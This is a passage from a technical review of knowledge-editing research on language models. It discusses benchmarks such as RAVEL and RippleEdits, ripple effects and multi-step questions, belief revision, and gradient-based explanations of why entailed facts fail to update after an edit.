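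If the subject vector mainly contains prominent attributes, it may not include every fact the model stores about Messi. It probably encodes his sport and country, but his father's name may be encoded much more weakly or may appear only after the model has processed the relation.

### Swapping one attribute and keeping the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested separability more directly. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each type. The basic operation replaces part of one entity's vector with the same part of another's. For example, the researcher gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces part of the vector at "Paris" with the same part of the vector at "Tokyo" from another text. If the model now outputs "Asia", that part carries the continent. The researcher then makes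 the same swap in "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the swap has changed the continent without changing the language.

Two scores measure how well a method separates attributes. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share of other attributes that keep their original answers. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which part of the subject vector to swap in each layer of Llama-2-7B. Multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), which learns a small set of directions by training for both scores at once, performed best.

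MDAS scored 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts, while swapping the whole vector scored about 40. These averages are modest, since a swap that changed nothing would average around 50, with about 100 for isolation and about 0 for cause. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to break the vector into features without attribute labels, scored slightly below that baseline.

Among the attributes of cities, MDAS could change the continent without changing the language, and vice versa. This is strong evidence against the strong bundle, at least for these two attributes, because the swap changes the subject vector itself and the rest of the model processes it normally. The side effects depend on which directions are swapped. When Huang and colleagues trained only for the cause score, swapping the directions they found for the continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. MDAS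 largely removed these side effects. ROME's objective has the same weakness as training only for the cause score, since it mostly rewards changing the target attribute.

None of the supervised methods could cleanly separate other pairs, such as a city's country and language, or its latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that these links may be unavoidable in the model. Their search can't prove this, because it covered only the last token of the name, and only single neurons or linear directions. The model may also work out that people in Paris speak French partly from the fact that Paris is in France. If so, changing the country to Japan should change the language too, even if the two attributes are stored separately in the vector.

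Separation also improves with depth. The isolation score for the country attribute rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers as Llama-2-7B. Subject-token edits may therefore act before the model has fully separated the attributes, which could make it harder to change one without affecting the others.

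Later benchmarks have adapted the test. *SAEBench* (2025) uses it to evaluate sparse autoencoders and trains a mask to select which of their features to swap. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, applies the test to the country, continent and language of cities. Its results generally suggest that methods can find and separate these attributes, but the evidence is weaker for Llama-3 models.

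## Do the facts that follow from an edit get updated?

Editing Messi's native language should not change his club, but it should change facts that follow from the edit, such as the branch his language belongs to. A full test of an edit therefore needs both facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that includes both.

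### Six tests for one edit

The paper's running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six criteria then test what the edited model says about related facts:

- **Logical generalisation:** siblinghood is symmetric, so Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
- **Compositionality I:** the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's profession. The model has to combine the new fact with something it knows about the new object.
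- **Compositionality II:** the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Carminowe, because Prince founded it. Here the edited fact is the last step.
- **Subject aliasing:** Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, should have the same new sibling.
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling, since a person can have several.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother should stay the same.

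Cohen and colleagues decided which facts should change by going through 54 relations by hand and listing the other relations that depend on each. The list for "mother" includes siblings, aunts and uncles. For every dependent relation, they wrote a rule that computes the new answer from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Any of the 54 relations that is not on the edited relation's list counts as unrelated, and the relation-specificity test requires the model to still give the old answer for it.

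The edits come in three subsets: "recent", with 2,000 facts added to or changed in Wikidata after July 2022; "random", with 1,000 false facts about entities of all levels of popularity; and "popular", with 1,000 false facts about subjects of heavily read Wikipedia pages. These total 4,000, although the paper's abstract gives 5K.

A test question counts towards the scores only if the model gives the edit's new object when asked directly and could already produce the facts behind the question before the edit. For example, after an edit to Prince's mother, a question about his new siblings counts only if the model could already name the new mother's children. A low score therefore can't be explained by a failed edit or by facts the model lacked. An answer is correct if the right object, or another name for it, appears within 20 tokens. For unrelated facts, this is stricter than the test in *Relation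 Also Knows*, where the old answer only has to be more probable than the new object.

### Results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

These are GPT-2 XL's scores, averaged over the three subsets.

| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

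Every score is below 40. With each of the three editors, the edited models failed to give the right new answer for most of the facts that should have changed, and they no longer gave the old answer for most of the facts that should have stayed the same. Aliases were the exception. In every setting, the models gave the new answer to at least 86.8% of the questions that used another name for the subject.

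MEND's relation specificity in Cohen and colleagues' test is surprisingly low, given that it scored 85.6 on GPT-2 XL in *Relation Also Knows*. Cohen and colleagues count only successful edits and require the model to give the old answer itself, and either difference could explain the gap. Among successful edits, MEND seems to damage the subject's other facts about as much as ROME does.

The averages also combine subsets with very different scores. ROME edits to GPT-J scored 53.8 on logical generalisation for random entities but only 5.5 for popular ones. MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL show a similar drop, from 58.4 to 6.7. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on each edit. Consistent with this, their popular subjects have an average of 115 facts in Wikidata, compared with 13 for the random ones. But the filter may also contribute to the gap. On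 GPT-J, it kept only 34% of the test questions in the random subset, compared with 76% in the popular subset, so the two scores cover quite different selections of facts.

Cohen and colleagues read and categorized 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and method. "No effect" means the model still gave the old object, "abstention" means it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and "noise" means it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. "In context" refers to edits that only state the new fact in the prompt.

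| Model | Method | No effect | Abstention | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| | In context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| | In context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA 7B | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| | In context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In each row, the answer changed in at least 68% of the failures, so in most failures the edit had the wrong effect rather than no effect. However, the sample seems to mix all six criteria, including those that test whether a fact stays the same. The old object is the correct answer to those questions, so a failure on them can never count as "no effect". For facts that should have changed, the table therefore probably understates the share of failures in which the model kept the old object.

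### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested in-context editing, a simple method that puts a sentence such as "Imagine that Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince" before the test question and lets the unedited model answer. It beat ROME on average on both models where they compared the two, by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA 7B. On LLaMA, it scored higher on both lists of facts.

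| Subset | Criterion | ROME | In context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Logical generalisation | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| | Relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular | Logical generalisation | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| | Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |

For popular entities, LLaMA kept 78.0% of the unrelated facts after in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, and 20.6% after a ROME edit. In-context editing also updated more than twice as many of the entailed facts. There is therefore not always a trade-off between protecting unrelated facts and updating entailed ones. In-context editing did worse than ROME in a few cases, such as compositionality I with recent facts on GPT-NeoX, where it scored 29.0 and ROME scored 54.3.

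A bigger model did not solve the remaining problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 31.0 on logical generalisation for popular entities, below LLaMA's 57.2. When Cohen and colleagues examined 100 of its responses to such questions, GPT-3 had declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA. The word "imagine" in the prompt may encourage this, and declining is sometimes reasonable when the premise is false and leaves much open.

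The advantage of supplying the new fact in the prompt persists on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested several methods on the same 100 edits from RippleEdits. On Qwen2.5-7B, supplying the fact in the prompt gave an overall score of 0.44, compared with 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME. The unedited model also scored 0.15, so ROME gave no improvement on this measure. On GPT-J, the scores were 0.40 with the fact in the prompt, 0.14 for AlphaEdit, 0.13 for ROME and 0.07 for the unedited model.

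In-context editing is easier in Cohen and colleagues' comparison than it would be in use, because every prompt already contains the relevant fact. A system with thousands of stored edits would need another component to decide which of them, if any, are relevant to a question. Singh found that three common datasets can't test this decision, because across 1,689 questions, getting the right answer never required ignoring the stored edits.

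### Supplying the consequences as edits

An editor can also write the facts that follow from an edit into the weights along with the edited fact. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used logical rules to help generate related facts for each edit and gave them to every editor they tested. Given these facts, ROME scored 52.6 on logical generalisation with GPT-J and 53.8 with LLaMA3-8B on the popular subset.

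These scores are far higher than the 5.5 that Cohen and colleagues measured, but they measure how well ROME inserts consequences that somebody has already worked out, not whether consequences follow from an edit on their own. Even with the consequences supplied, ROME missed nearly half of them. Supplying them didn't protect the unrelated facts either, as ROME's relation specificity was 37.5 on GPT-J and 36.1 on LLaMA3-8B. The paper that reports these scores also proposes its own method, which plans the new values for all the related facts together. With LLaMA3-8B, that method scored 72.1 on logical generalisation and 72.4 on relation specificity. It is still some way from reliable, and it needs a list of the consequences before it can start.

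Logical generalisation is also hard to measure well because RippleEdits has, on average, only about three questions on it per edit. When Park and Jo compared two versions of MEMIT on diffusion models, only eight or nine edits per model succeeded with both versions and had a logical generalisation question. With so few edits, a single one moves the score by more than 10 points.

### Questions that take two steps

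Suppose an edit changes a woman's citizenship to Japan. The model may then answer "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but fail when asked who is the head of state of her country of citizenship. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses the term "reasoning gap" for when a model recalls single facts reliably but fails multi-step questions.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the gap on 213 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-step questions about edited facts. In each question, an edited fact comes before an unedited one, as in the Japanese example, and the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The "own knowledge" column shows how often the unedited model answers the same questions correctly with the original facts. CaKE is an editor that trains the model on practice questions written by another language model.

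| Model | Own knowledge | Fine-tuning | CaKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The models are poor at such questions even without an edit, so about half of the failures might have happened anyway. Editing adds a further loss of roughly 20 points. Missing facts don't explain this loss. When Shi asked for the edited fact directly, the three smaller models gave it 97% to 100% of the time, and the unedited models answered 86% to 91% of the second steps correctly. CaKE's practice questions were meant to teach this kind of reasoning, but they helped little or not at all.

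Accuracy depends heavily on where the edited fact falls in the order of steps. When it comes last, its new object is the answer to the whole question, and accuracy after fine-tuning is 81% to 89%. Such questions made up 241 of the 300 test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, so the average over the whole test set can be high while the model gets most of the harder questions, where the edited fact comes earlier, wrong.

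AlphaEdit, which changes the MLP output at the subject's name, shows the opposite pattern. It scored 0.46 to 0.53 when the edited fact came first, nearly as high as the models scored on facts they already knew. But when the question described the edited subject indirectly, as in "the founder of Paisley Park Records", it was right only 2% to 12% of the time. ROME also does poorly on two-step questions. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, repeating the edit at several layers raised accuracy by at least 15.5 points, an increase of 96%, so a single edit got only about 16% right.

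Letting the model write out the intermediate steps can help. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory that the model reads as it runs. On edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases, it was about as accurate as fine-tuning when the model had to answer at once, but more accurate when the model reasoned step by step, including on questions with four steps. Once the model has written that the woman is a citizen of Japan, it can continue from that sentence.

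### Rules mined from a knowledge graph

Writing dependency rules by hand is slow, and RippleEdits covers only the relations its builders chose. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the work. They collected facts about the entities in questions from two editing datasets, MLaKE and MQuAKE, using DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They used a program called AMIE3 to find regularities in these facts and express them as rules. They then used a language model to write questions and answers from the rules and facts.

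The experiments covered three editors on three sizes of GPT-2, starting from 831 questions from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE. The main score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. On MLaKE with GPT-2 large, ROME scored 10.2 on the edited facts and 6.1 on the related ones. Constrained fine-tuning scored 24.6 and 0.5, the largest gap in the paper.

Knowledge Neurons, which changes individual neurons, showed the reverse pattern on GPT-2 XL. It scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the related ones in MLaKE, and 4.7 and 18.5 in MQuAKE. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalises well, but the model hardly adopted the edits, so they can't have spread to their consequences. The expected answers come from the DBpedia facts, and many may be true regardless of the edit, which would let a method that barely changes the model do well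 on them.

The sample questions support this suspicion. One asks for the occupation of the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the expected answer is "author". The rule behind it concerns two entries that have the same thumbnail image, and it's hard to see which edit would change the answer. ROME's low scores on the edited facts themselves are also odd, since it inserts nearly every fact in other tests. The benchmark addresses a real need, because hand-written rules don't scale, but these results are weak evidence of how well models update entailed facts after an edit. They also come only from GPT-2 models.

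### Entailed, or only probable?

A more basic problem is that a rule can require a change that is only probable. In the example Moteu Ngoli and colleagues use to introduce their benchmark, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian, and the rule requires her husband's nationality to change too. Spouses often share a nationality, but they don't have to.

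RippleEdits has the same problem in places. In its relation-specificity example, a new sibling should not change Prince's mother. But one of the hand-written rules derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would give Prince a new mother once the edit made Carminowe his brother. Neither answer is certain, because the two could be half-brothers with the same father. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 test questions by hand and found all of them sound, but they checked whether the entity and relation types matched, not whether the answer followed from the edit.

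*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects such cases to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. New information often leaves several possibilities open. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both could be Canadian, or both could come from somewhere else, so an edit dataset can't label any one new nationality for Obama as correct. Labelling is hard even when the label is only a probability. Experts could reasonably disagree, for example, about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous.

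The right response also depends on what the agent believed before. Suppose that Messi's native language really were German. Should the model still call him Argentine? Some invented numbers show why there is no general answer. Say that 90% of German citizens and 1% of Argentine citizens are native speakers of German, and compare only these two nationalities. If everything else the model has learned about Messi makes Argentine 10,000 times as likely as German, the odds after the edit are

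$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.01}{1 \times 0.9} \approx 111$$

to 1 in favour of Argentine, and his nationality should stay the same. For an obscure player whom the model considers Argentine at odds of only 10 to 1, the same calculation gives 1 to 9, so German becomes the better answer. The edit and the relation are the same in both cases, but one player's nationality should change and the other's shouldn't. A hand-written list of dependent relations can't express this, because it treats all subjects alike.

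Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the right probabilities are known. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on sentences about a made-up world, where some properties depend on others. Place of birth influences citizenship, for example, and place of education influences occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same data then calculates what a rational agent should believe after each edit:

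$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

For example, $r_u$ might be place of birth and $r_d$ citizenship. For each possible birthplace $o_u$, the formula weights how often people born there have citizenship $o_d$ by how likely it is that subject $s$ was born there.

They edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change to its MLP output matrices. The model adopted the edited facts 100% of the time. But when an edit should have changed the answer about the dependent property, according to the Bayesian agent, the model gave the agent's new answer only 1% of the time. In one example, a new place of education should have changed a woman's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change. Its answers about other subjects hardly changed.

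This is clear evidence that fine-tuning on one fact does not make a model revise the facts that depend on it. It is less clear that a model should behave like this Bayesian agent outside the artificial world. The subject $s$ appears in the formula only through its birthplace, so direct statements in the text about that person's citizenship have no effect. That suits the artificial world, where the researchers generated citizenship from birthplace. But for a model trained on thousands of articles that call Messi Argentine, those articles are much better evidence of his citizenship than his birthplace is. The transformer was also small, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger one might do better.

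Borderline cases affect both kinds of score. When an edit changes someone's language, a benchmark that lists nationality as unrelated counts any change in nationality as damage, even if it is a reasonable inference. A benchmark that lists nationality as dependent fails a model that sensibly keeps a well-supported nationality. Some of the spill-over in earlier experiments may therefore be reasonable updating, such as a few of the changes that followed when an edit made Marco Reus British. Not all of it can be, because Takahashi and colleagues found heavy spill-over in graphs of random links, where no fact makes another more likely. The failures on symmetric relations aren't borderline, because if Carminowe is Prince's brother, Prince must be Carminowe's brother.

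## Why do entailed facts not follow the edit?

If Nicholas Carminowe becomes Prince's brother, Prince must also become Carminowe's brother, but a ROME edit has almost no way to change the second fact. A question about Carminowe's siblings doesn't mention Prince, so the edited layer receives Carminowe's key, which is usually too different from Prince's for the layer to add much of the edit's vector to its output.

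When the entailed fact is about the edited subject, such as the branch of Messi's new native language, the changed vector does reach the model's later layers. But ROME optimized that vector only to make the model answer "German" to one prompt, so the model will answer "Germanic" only if those layers can derive it from the vector.

This explanation covers ROME and similar methods. A more general one would apply to any small change to the weights.

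### Comparing the gradients of two facts

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose a measure called GradSim. It starts from the gradient of a fact, which records how the probability of the answer would change if each weight in the model increased slightly. GradSim is the cosine between the gradients of two facts:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

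Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the fact to be edited, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Qin and colleagues treat a high cosine as a sign that the model stores the two facts in similar places. If a small weight change follows the gradient of $x$, the probability of $a_y$ changes roughly in proportion to GradSim. The probability rises if the cosine is positive and stays about the same if it is zero.

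The measure fits the explanation for ROME. For the output matrix of one MLP layer, and counting only the last token of the name, a fact's gradient is a column vector $\delta$ times the key as a row vector, where $\delta$ is the direction in which the value should move. The cosine then splits into two factors:

$$\text{GradSim} = \cos(\delta_x, \delta_y)\,\cos(k_x, k_y)$$

The second factor is close to zero for Prince and Carminowe. For two facts about Messi, it is close to 1, so the result depends on the first factor. The first factor is often small, since *Beyond the Covariance Trap* found that the directions towards new objects were nearly perpendicular for different relations.

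Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, using ROME and MEMIT to make edits from RippleEdits, mostly to popular entities. They measured propagation by how many of 50 sampled answers contained the right one, how much the log-probability of the right answer rose, and how large that rise was relative to the rise for the edited fact. GradSim correlated strongly with propagation across models, editors and measures, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85.

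The size of this correlation may be somewhat misleading because the results fall into two clusters, which can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. Qin and colleagues suggest that the clusters are successful and unsuccessful edits. One cluster may instead contain the questions whose right answer is the edit's new object, such as those that use another name for the subject. These questions are easy for the editor, and their gradients should be very similar to that of the edited fact. However, Qin and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent across the separate tests, which counts against this second explanation.

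### When "Syria" is the answer to everything

Their main example changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. When asked afterwards which language he speaks, the edited model may answer "Syria". They call this an over-ripple error and give Arabic as the right answer. Arabic is only probable, since a person can become a Syrian citizen without learning it, but "Syria" is wrong because it is not a language.

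For questions like this, the edit's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for the new object than to the one for the right answer. This makes sense because making "Syria" more likely after one question about DiCaprio moves his vector towards that word, which is also the wrong answer to the other question. The gradient for "Arabic" points towards a different word, and the objective doesn't include the fact that Syrians usually speak Arabic. The same mechanism would explain much of the spill-over in earlier sections, where the new object replaced the answers to questions about other relations.

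Negation causes a similar error. After the edit, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 continued "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probability of the new object rose almost in parallel for the statements with and without "not", and the gradients of the two statements were very similar.

This result doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which links failures on negation to very low GradSim. The results are more consistent if GradSim indicates how much an edit carries over to another question, whether or not it should. GradSim is high for negated questions, where the edit carries over when it shouldn't. It is close to zero when the researchers edit the bilingual model Baichuan in Chinese or English and test it in the other language, where the edit rarely carries over.

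### What the correlation leaves open

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a correlation between gradient similarity and propagation. They did not change how similar two gradients were and check whether propagation improved. Questions that resemble the edited one in wording and answer would tend to have similar gradients and also be easy to update, so this resemblance could explain the correlation.

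The results for facts that should stay the same are a bigger problem for the idea of shared storage. If two facts share weights, changing one should disturb the other whether or not logic requires it. An edit that makes "United States" less likely should most damage old answers with similar gradients. But on RippleEdits' tests of relation specificity and preservation, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability.

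They take this as confirmation that GradSim matters specifically where facts should change. However, nothing in the weights marks which facts should change, so shared storage alone can't explain the difference. GradSim may instead reflect something about the entailed facts themselves, such as how closely their answers are associated with the new object.

In their paper on joint neighbourhood optimisation, Huang and colleagues found a similar difference on GPT-J. They applied five editors to single facts and divided the edits into thirds by gradient similarity at the edited layer. With most editors, the models updated more of the entailed facts when the similarity was higher, but similarity was less strongly linked to damage to other facts. This evidence is also only correlational.

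### Can a linear update be logically consistent?

The negation failure has a simple geometric description, and Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, use it as the starting point for a broader argument that small weight changes alone can't guarantee consistency between logically related facts. They give each statement $q$ a score $s(q)$, such as the model's score for the correct object. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the score changes by approximately

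$$\Delta s(q) \approx \langle \phi_q, \Delta\theta \rangle, \qquad \phi_q = \nabla_\theta s(q)$$

Suppose $q$ is "DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria". A consistent model that becomes more confident of $q$ should become less confident of its negation by the same amount. For this to hold for every weight change, the gradient of the negation must be $-\phi_q$, so the cosine between the two gradients must be −1.

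Chang and colleagues measured this cosine on Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and on Olmo3-7B, and found that the gradients were strongly aligned, with cosines around +0.85. If the two gradients have the same length, an update along $\phi_q$ that raises the score of $q$ by 1 also raises the score of its negation by 0.85, when it should lower that score by 1.

They took these gradients only from the last transformer block and the output layer, where much of the gradient may serve to make one word more likely after almost any similar prompt. ROME edits earlier layers, where the cosine could be different. Still, Qin and colleagues found the same kind of alignment in older models.

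If Prince's sibling is Carminowe, then Carminowe's sibling is Prince, so any update should change the scores of both statements by the same amount. This requires the two scores to have equal gradients. A model could in principle meet the requirements for both negation and reversal, but Chang and colleagues prove that its gradients would have to separate the two entities from the relation, so that negation flips the sign of only the relation part.

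Two-step questions are where they find a contradiction. The head of state of a woman's country is a certain person if two things are true: she is a citizen of Japan, and that person is Japan's head of state. A model that handles such questions consistently must therefore at least handle "and". The proof assumes the following:

- Scores change linearly with the weights.
- Logical consistency must hold for every small update, whether or not an editor would choose it.
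- The gradient of "$p$ and $q$" depends only on the gradients of $p$ and $q$, and any weighted sum of gradients that equals zero must still equal zero after "and $q$" is added to every statement in it.
- The gradient of "not $p$" is the gradient of $p$ with its sign reversed.

The third assumption forces the rule for combining gradients, $F$, to be linear in each of its two inputs. Let $u$ be the gradient of $p$. Since "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, we have $F(u, u) = u$. By the same reasoning for "not $p$", $F(-u, -u) = -u$. But if $F$ is linear in each input, the two minus signs cancel, and

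$$F(-u, -u) = F(u, u) = u$$

Both can be true only if $u = 0$. A statement with a zero gradient doesn't respond to small weight changes, so an editor could not change it this way. Chang and colleagues also show that the conflict doesn't disappear when negation reverses the gradient only approximately.

The proof is valid under these assumptions, but it applies less to actual editors than its conclusion suggests. An editor needs only one good update for the fact it changes, rather than consistency under every possible update, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen direction could work. They require consistency in every direction because safe directions may be hard to find and may change as the model learns. The result also doesn't rule out consistent edits made through large changes that alter the gradients along the way, or through in-context editing.

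The theorem also doesn't directly explain why current models fail on two-step questions. It assumes that negation reverses the gradient, which would give a cosine of −1, but the measured cosine in these models is +0.85. A model could still handle "and" well even if it handles negation badly.

Some local edits do carry over to two-step questions. In Shi's experiments, when the edited fact was the first of the two steps, AlphaEdit's accuracy was nearly as high as the models' accuracy on facts they already knew. The edit only had to change the first answer, because the model could look up the second answer while processing the question. The measured gradients are good evidence that updates handle negation badly, but the theorem is much weaker evidence that edits can't reach two-step consequences.

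### Wrong answers up to five links away

Entailed facts often stay the same after an edit, but the edit may still affect other facts considerably. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effects of updates through FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. The researchers used a language model to generate candidate facts, checked them against Wikidata, and kept only questions with one clear answer. Facts are linked if they share an entity, so two facts about France are one link apart.

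Each update replaced a true object with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. The model was then asked about facts one to five links away that it had previously gotten right. Most of these facts don't follow from the update and should stay the same. The flip rate, the share of these answers that became wrong, was 36% across the four models in one analysis, ranging from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B.

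Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) rather than subject-token edits. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers added these matrices to attention layers and trained them on 650 questions and answers, 150 of which were about the new fact.

Zhang and colleagues found that popular facts became wrong more often than unpopular ones in all four models. A fact is popular in their sense if many facts in the graph have the same object, so a fact whose answer is "United States" counts as popular even if its subject is obscure. If one update makes "United States" a less likely answer, the model may also get other questions with that answer wrong, which would fit the over-ripple errors. But popular answers may also be more common for certain relations, such as country, and Zhang and colleagues note that they have not separated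 the two explanations.

They also say that updating a popular fact causes more errors elsewhere, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B, but their breakdown for that model doesn't support this. The table shows flip rates for ten updated facts in each group, without any extra protection for other facts.

| Updated fact | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90.9 | 85.9 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
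| Average | 92.9 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Rare | 100.0 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 85.1 |

Updates to rare facts did the most damage on average. The 100% figure for one link is probably based on few questions, because rare facts have few neighbours. But rare facts also did more damage than popular ones at three, four and five links. The finding that popular facts are easier to damage is therefore better supported than the finding that they cause more damage.

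The flip rates fall only a little with distance. If errors spread from fact to fact through the graph, we would expect far fewer flips at five links than at two. More likely, this kind of training damages the model's answers in general. Zhang and colleagues included 50 unrelated questions to check for this but don't report the scores. In another test, they made 100 CounterFact updates together and asked about facts that shared no entity with the updates. Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9% of its correct answers and Gemma-4-31B lost 76.5%.

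Protecting some existing facts during training helped a little. Penalising changes to the model's predictions for 100 popular facts lowered the average flip rate on Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, while doing the same for random facts lowered it to 74.7%. This penalty preserves old answers but can't supply the new ones that follow from an update.

### Listing what should change and what should stay

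Huang and colleagues' joint neighbourhood optimisation gives the editor both lists. For an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump, logical rules generate a fact that should also change, the First Lady. The list of facts to keep includes the capital, currency and main language. The method then looks for a new value $v_i$ for the main edit and each fact that should change, by minimising

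$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each value close to the one the layer already returns, with a larger penalty when the key resembles that of a fact to keep ($d_i$ is the highest such similarity). The third pulls two values together when their keys are close and $s_{ij}$ is therefore large. If two facts share a subject and a key, this pushes them towards a single value, much as MEMIT-Merge does. The method then writes the values into the weights, unless they don't make the new answers likely enough. It rejected 31 of 839 edits on LLaMA3-8B for this reason.

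The method's higher scores could mean that consequences now follow from an edit, or only that the method is better at inserting the consequences on its list. Huang and colleagues ran a control on LLaMA3-8B in which every version used the same MEMIT-style weight update.

| Facts given to the editor | Logical generalisation | Two-step questions | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main edit only | 58.5 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
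| With facts to change | 61.2 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| With facts to change and keep | 61.6 | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| The same facts, planned jointly | 69.7 | 55.8 | 69.2 |

Adding the facts alone made little difference, so the gains come mainly from planning the values together. Logical generalisation is also much higher here than in Cohen and colleagues' tests. The main edit alone scored 58.5, so the supplied consequences are not the main reason for that gap. Differences in the models, questions or scoring probably explain most of it.

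The largest gain, 22.7 points, is in relation specificity, which measures how well facts are protected rather than how well changes propagate. For the facts on the "keep" list, the objective uses only their keys, not their answers, to set how strongly it penalises a large change. Removing the second term lowered relation specificity on LLaMA3-8B from 72.4 to 56.1 in the full version of the method, which suggests that much of the protection comes from keeping the added vectors small.

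Better planning may still help only by producing better extra edits, not by making one edit propagate to other facts. Huang and colleagues built their lists without the benchmark's questions or answers, but they used rules for the same kinds of consequence that the benchmark tests. For example, a rule that siblinghood is symmetric could add "Carminowe's sibling is Prince" to the list, which the benchmark also asks about. To measure propagation, they would have to leave some consequences off the list and test only those. They acknowledge that holding facts out in this way would strengthen the evidence, and that a finite list can't guarantee the right answer for any fact outside it.

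Extending the list of edits to include consequences two steps away raised the score on two-step questions only from 55.8 to 56.3. The gain should have been larger if the extra edits explained everything. The added facts may not have been the ones tested, or the editor may work less well with more facts in one update. Either way, the result doesn't show that the model inferred the missing consequences itself.

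The best evidence for some propagation comes from 200 MQuAKE cases on LLaMA3-8B. The editors received all the changed facts in each chain of reasoning, but not the multi-step question. After joint planning, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 46.4% of two-step questions and 24.5% of four-step questions. GLAME, an editor that uses a knowledge graph to find associated changes, reached 43.6% and 21.2% with the same facts. These questions required the model to combine facts, so the improvement doesn't come only from repeating inserted answers. But it is only about 3 points, much smaller than the gains on the benchmark whose consequences the rules were designed to supply.

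## What can an edit's side effects prove about where facts are stored?

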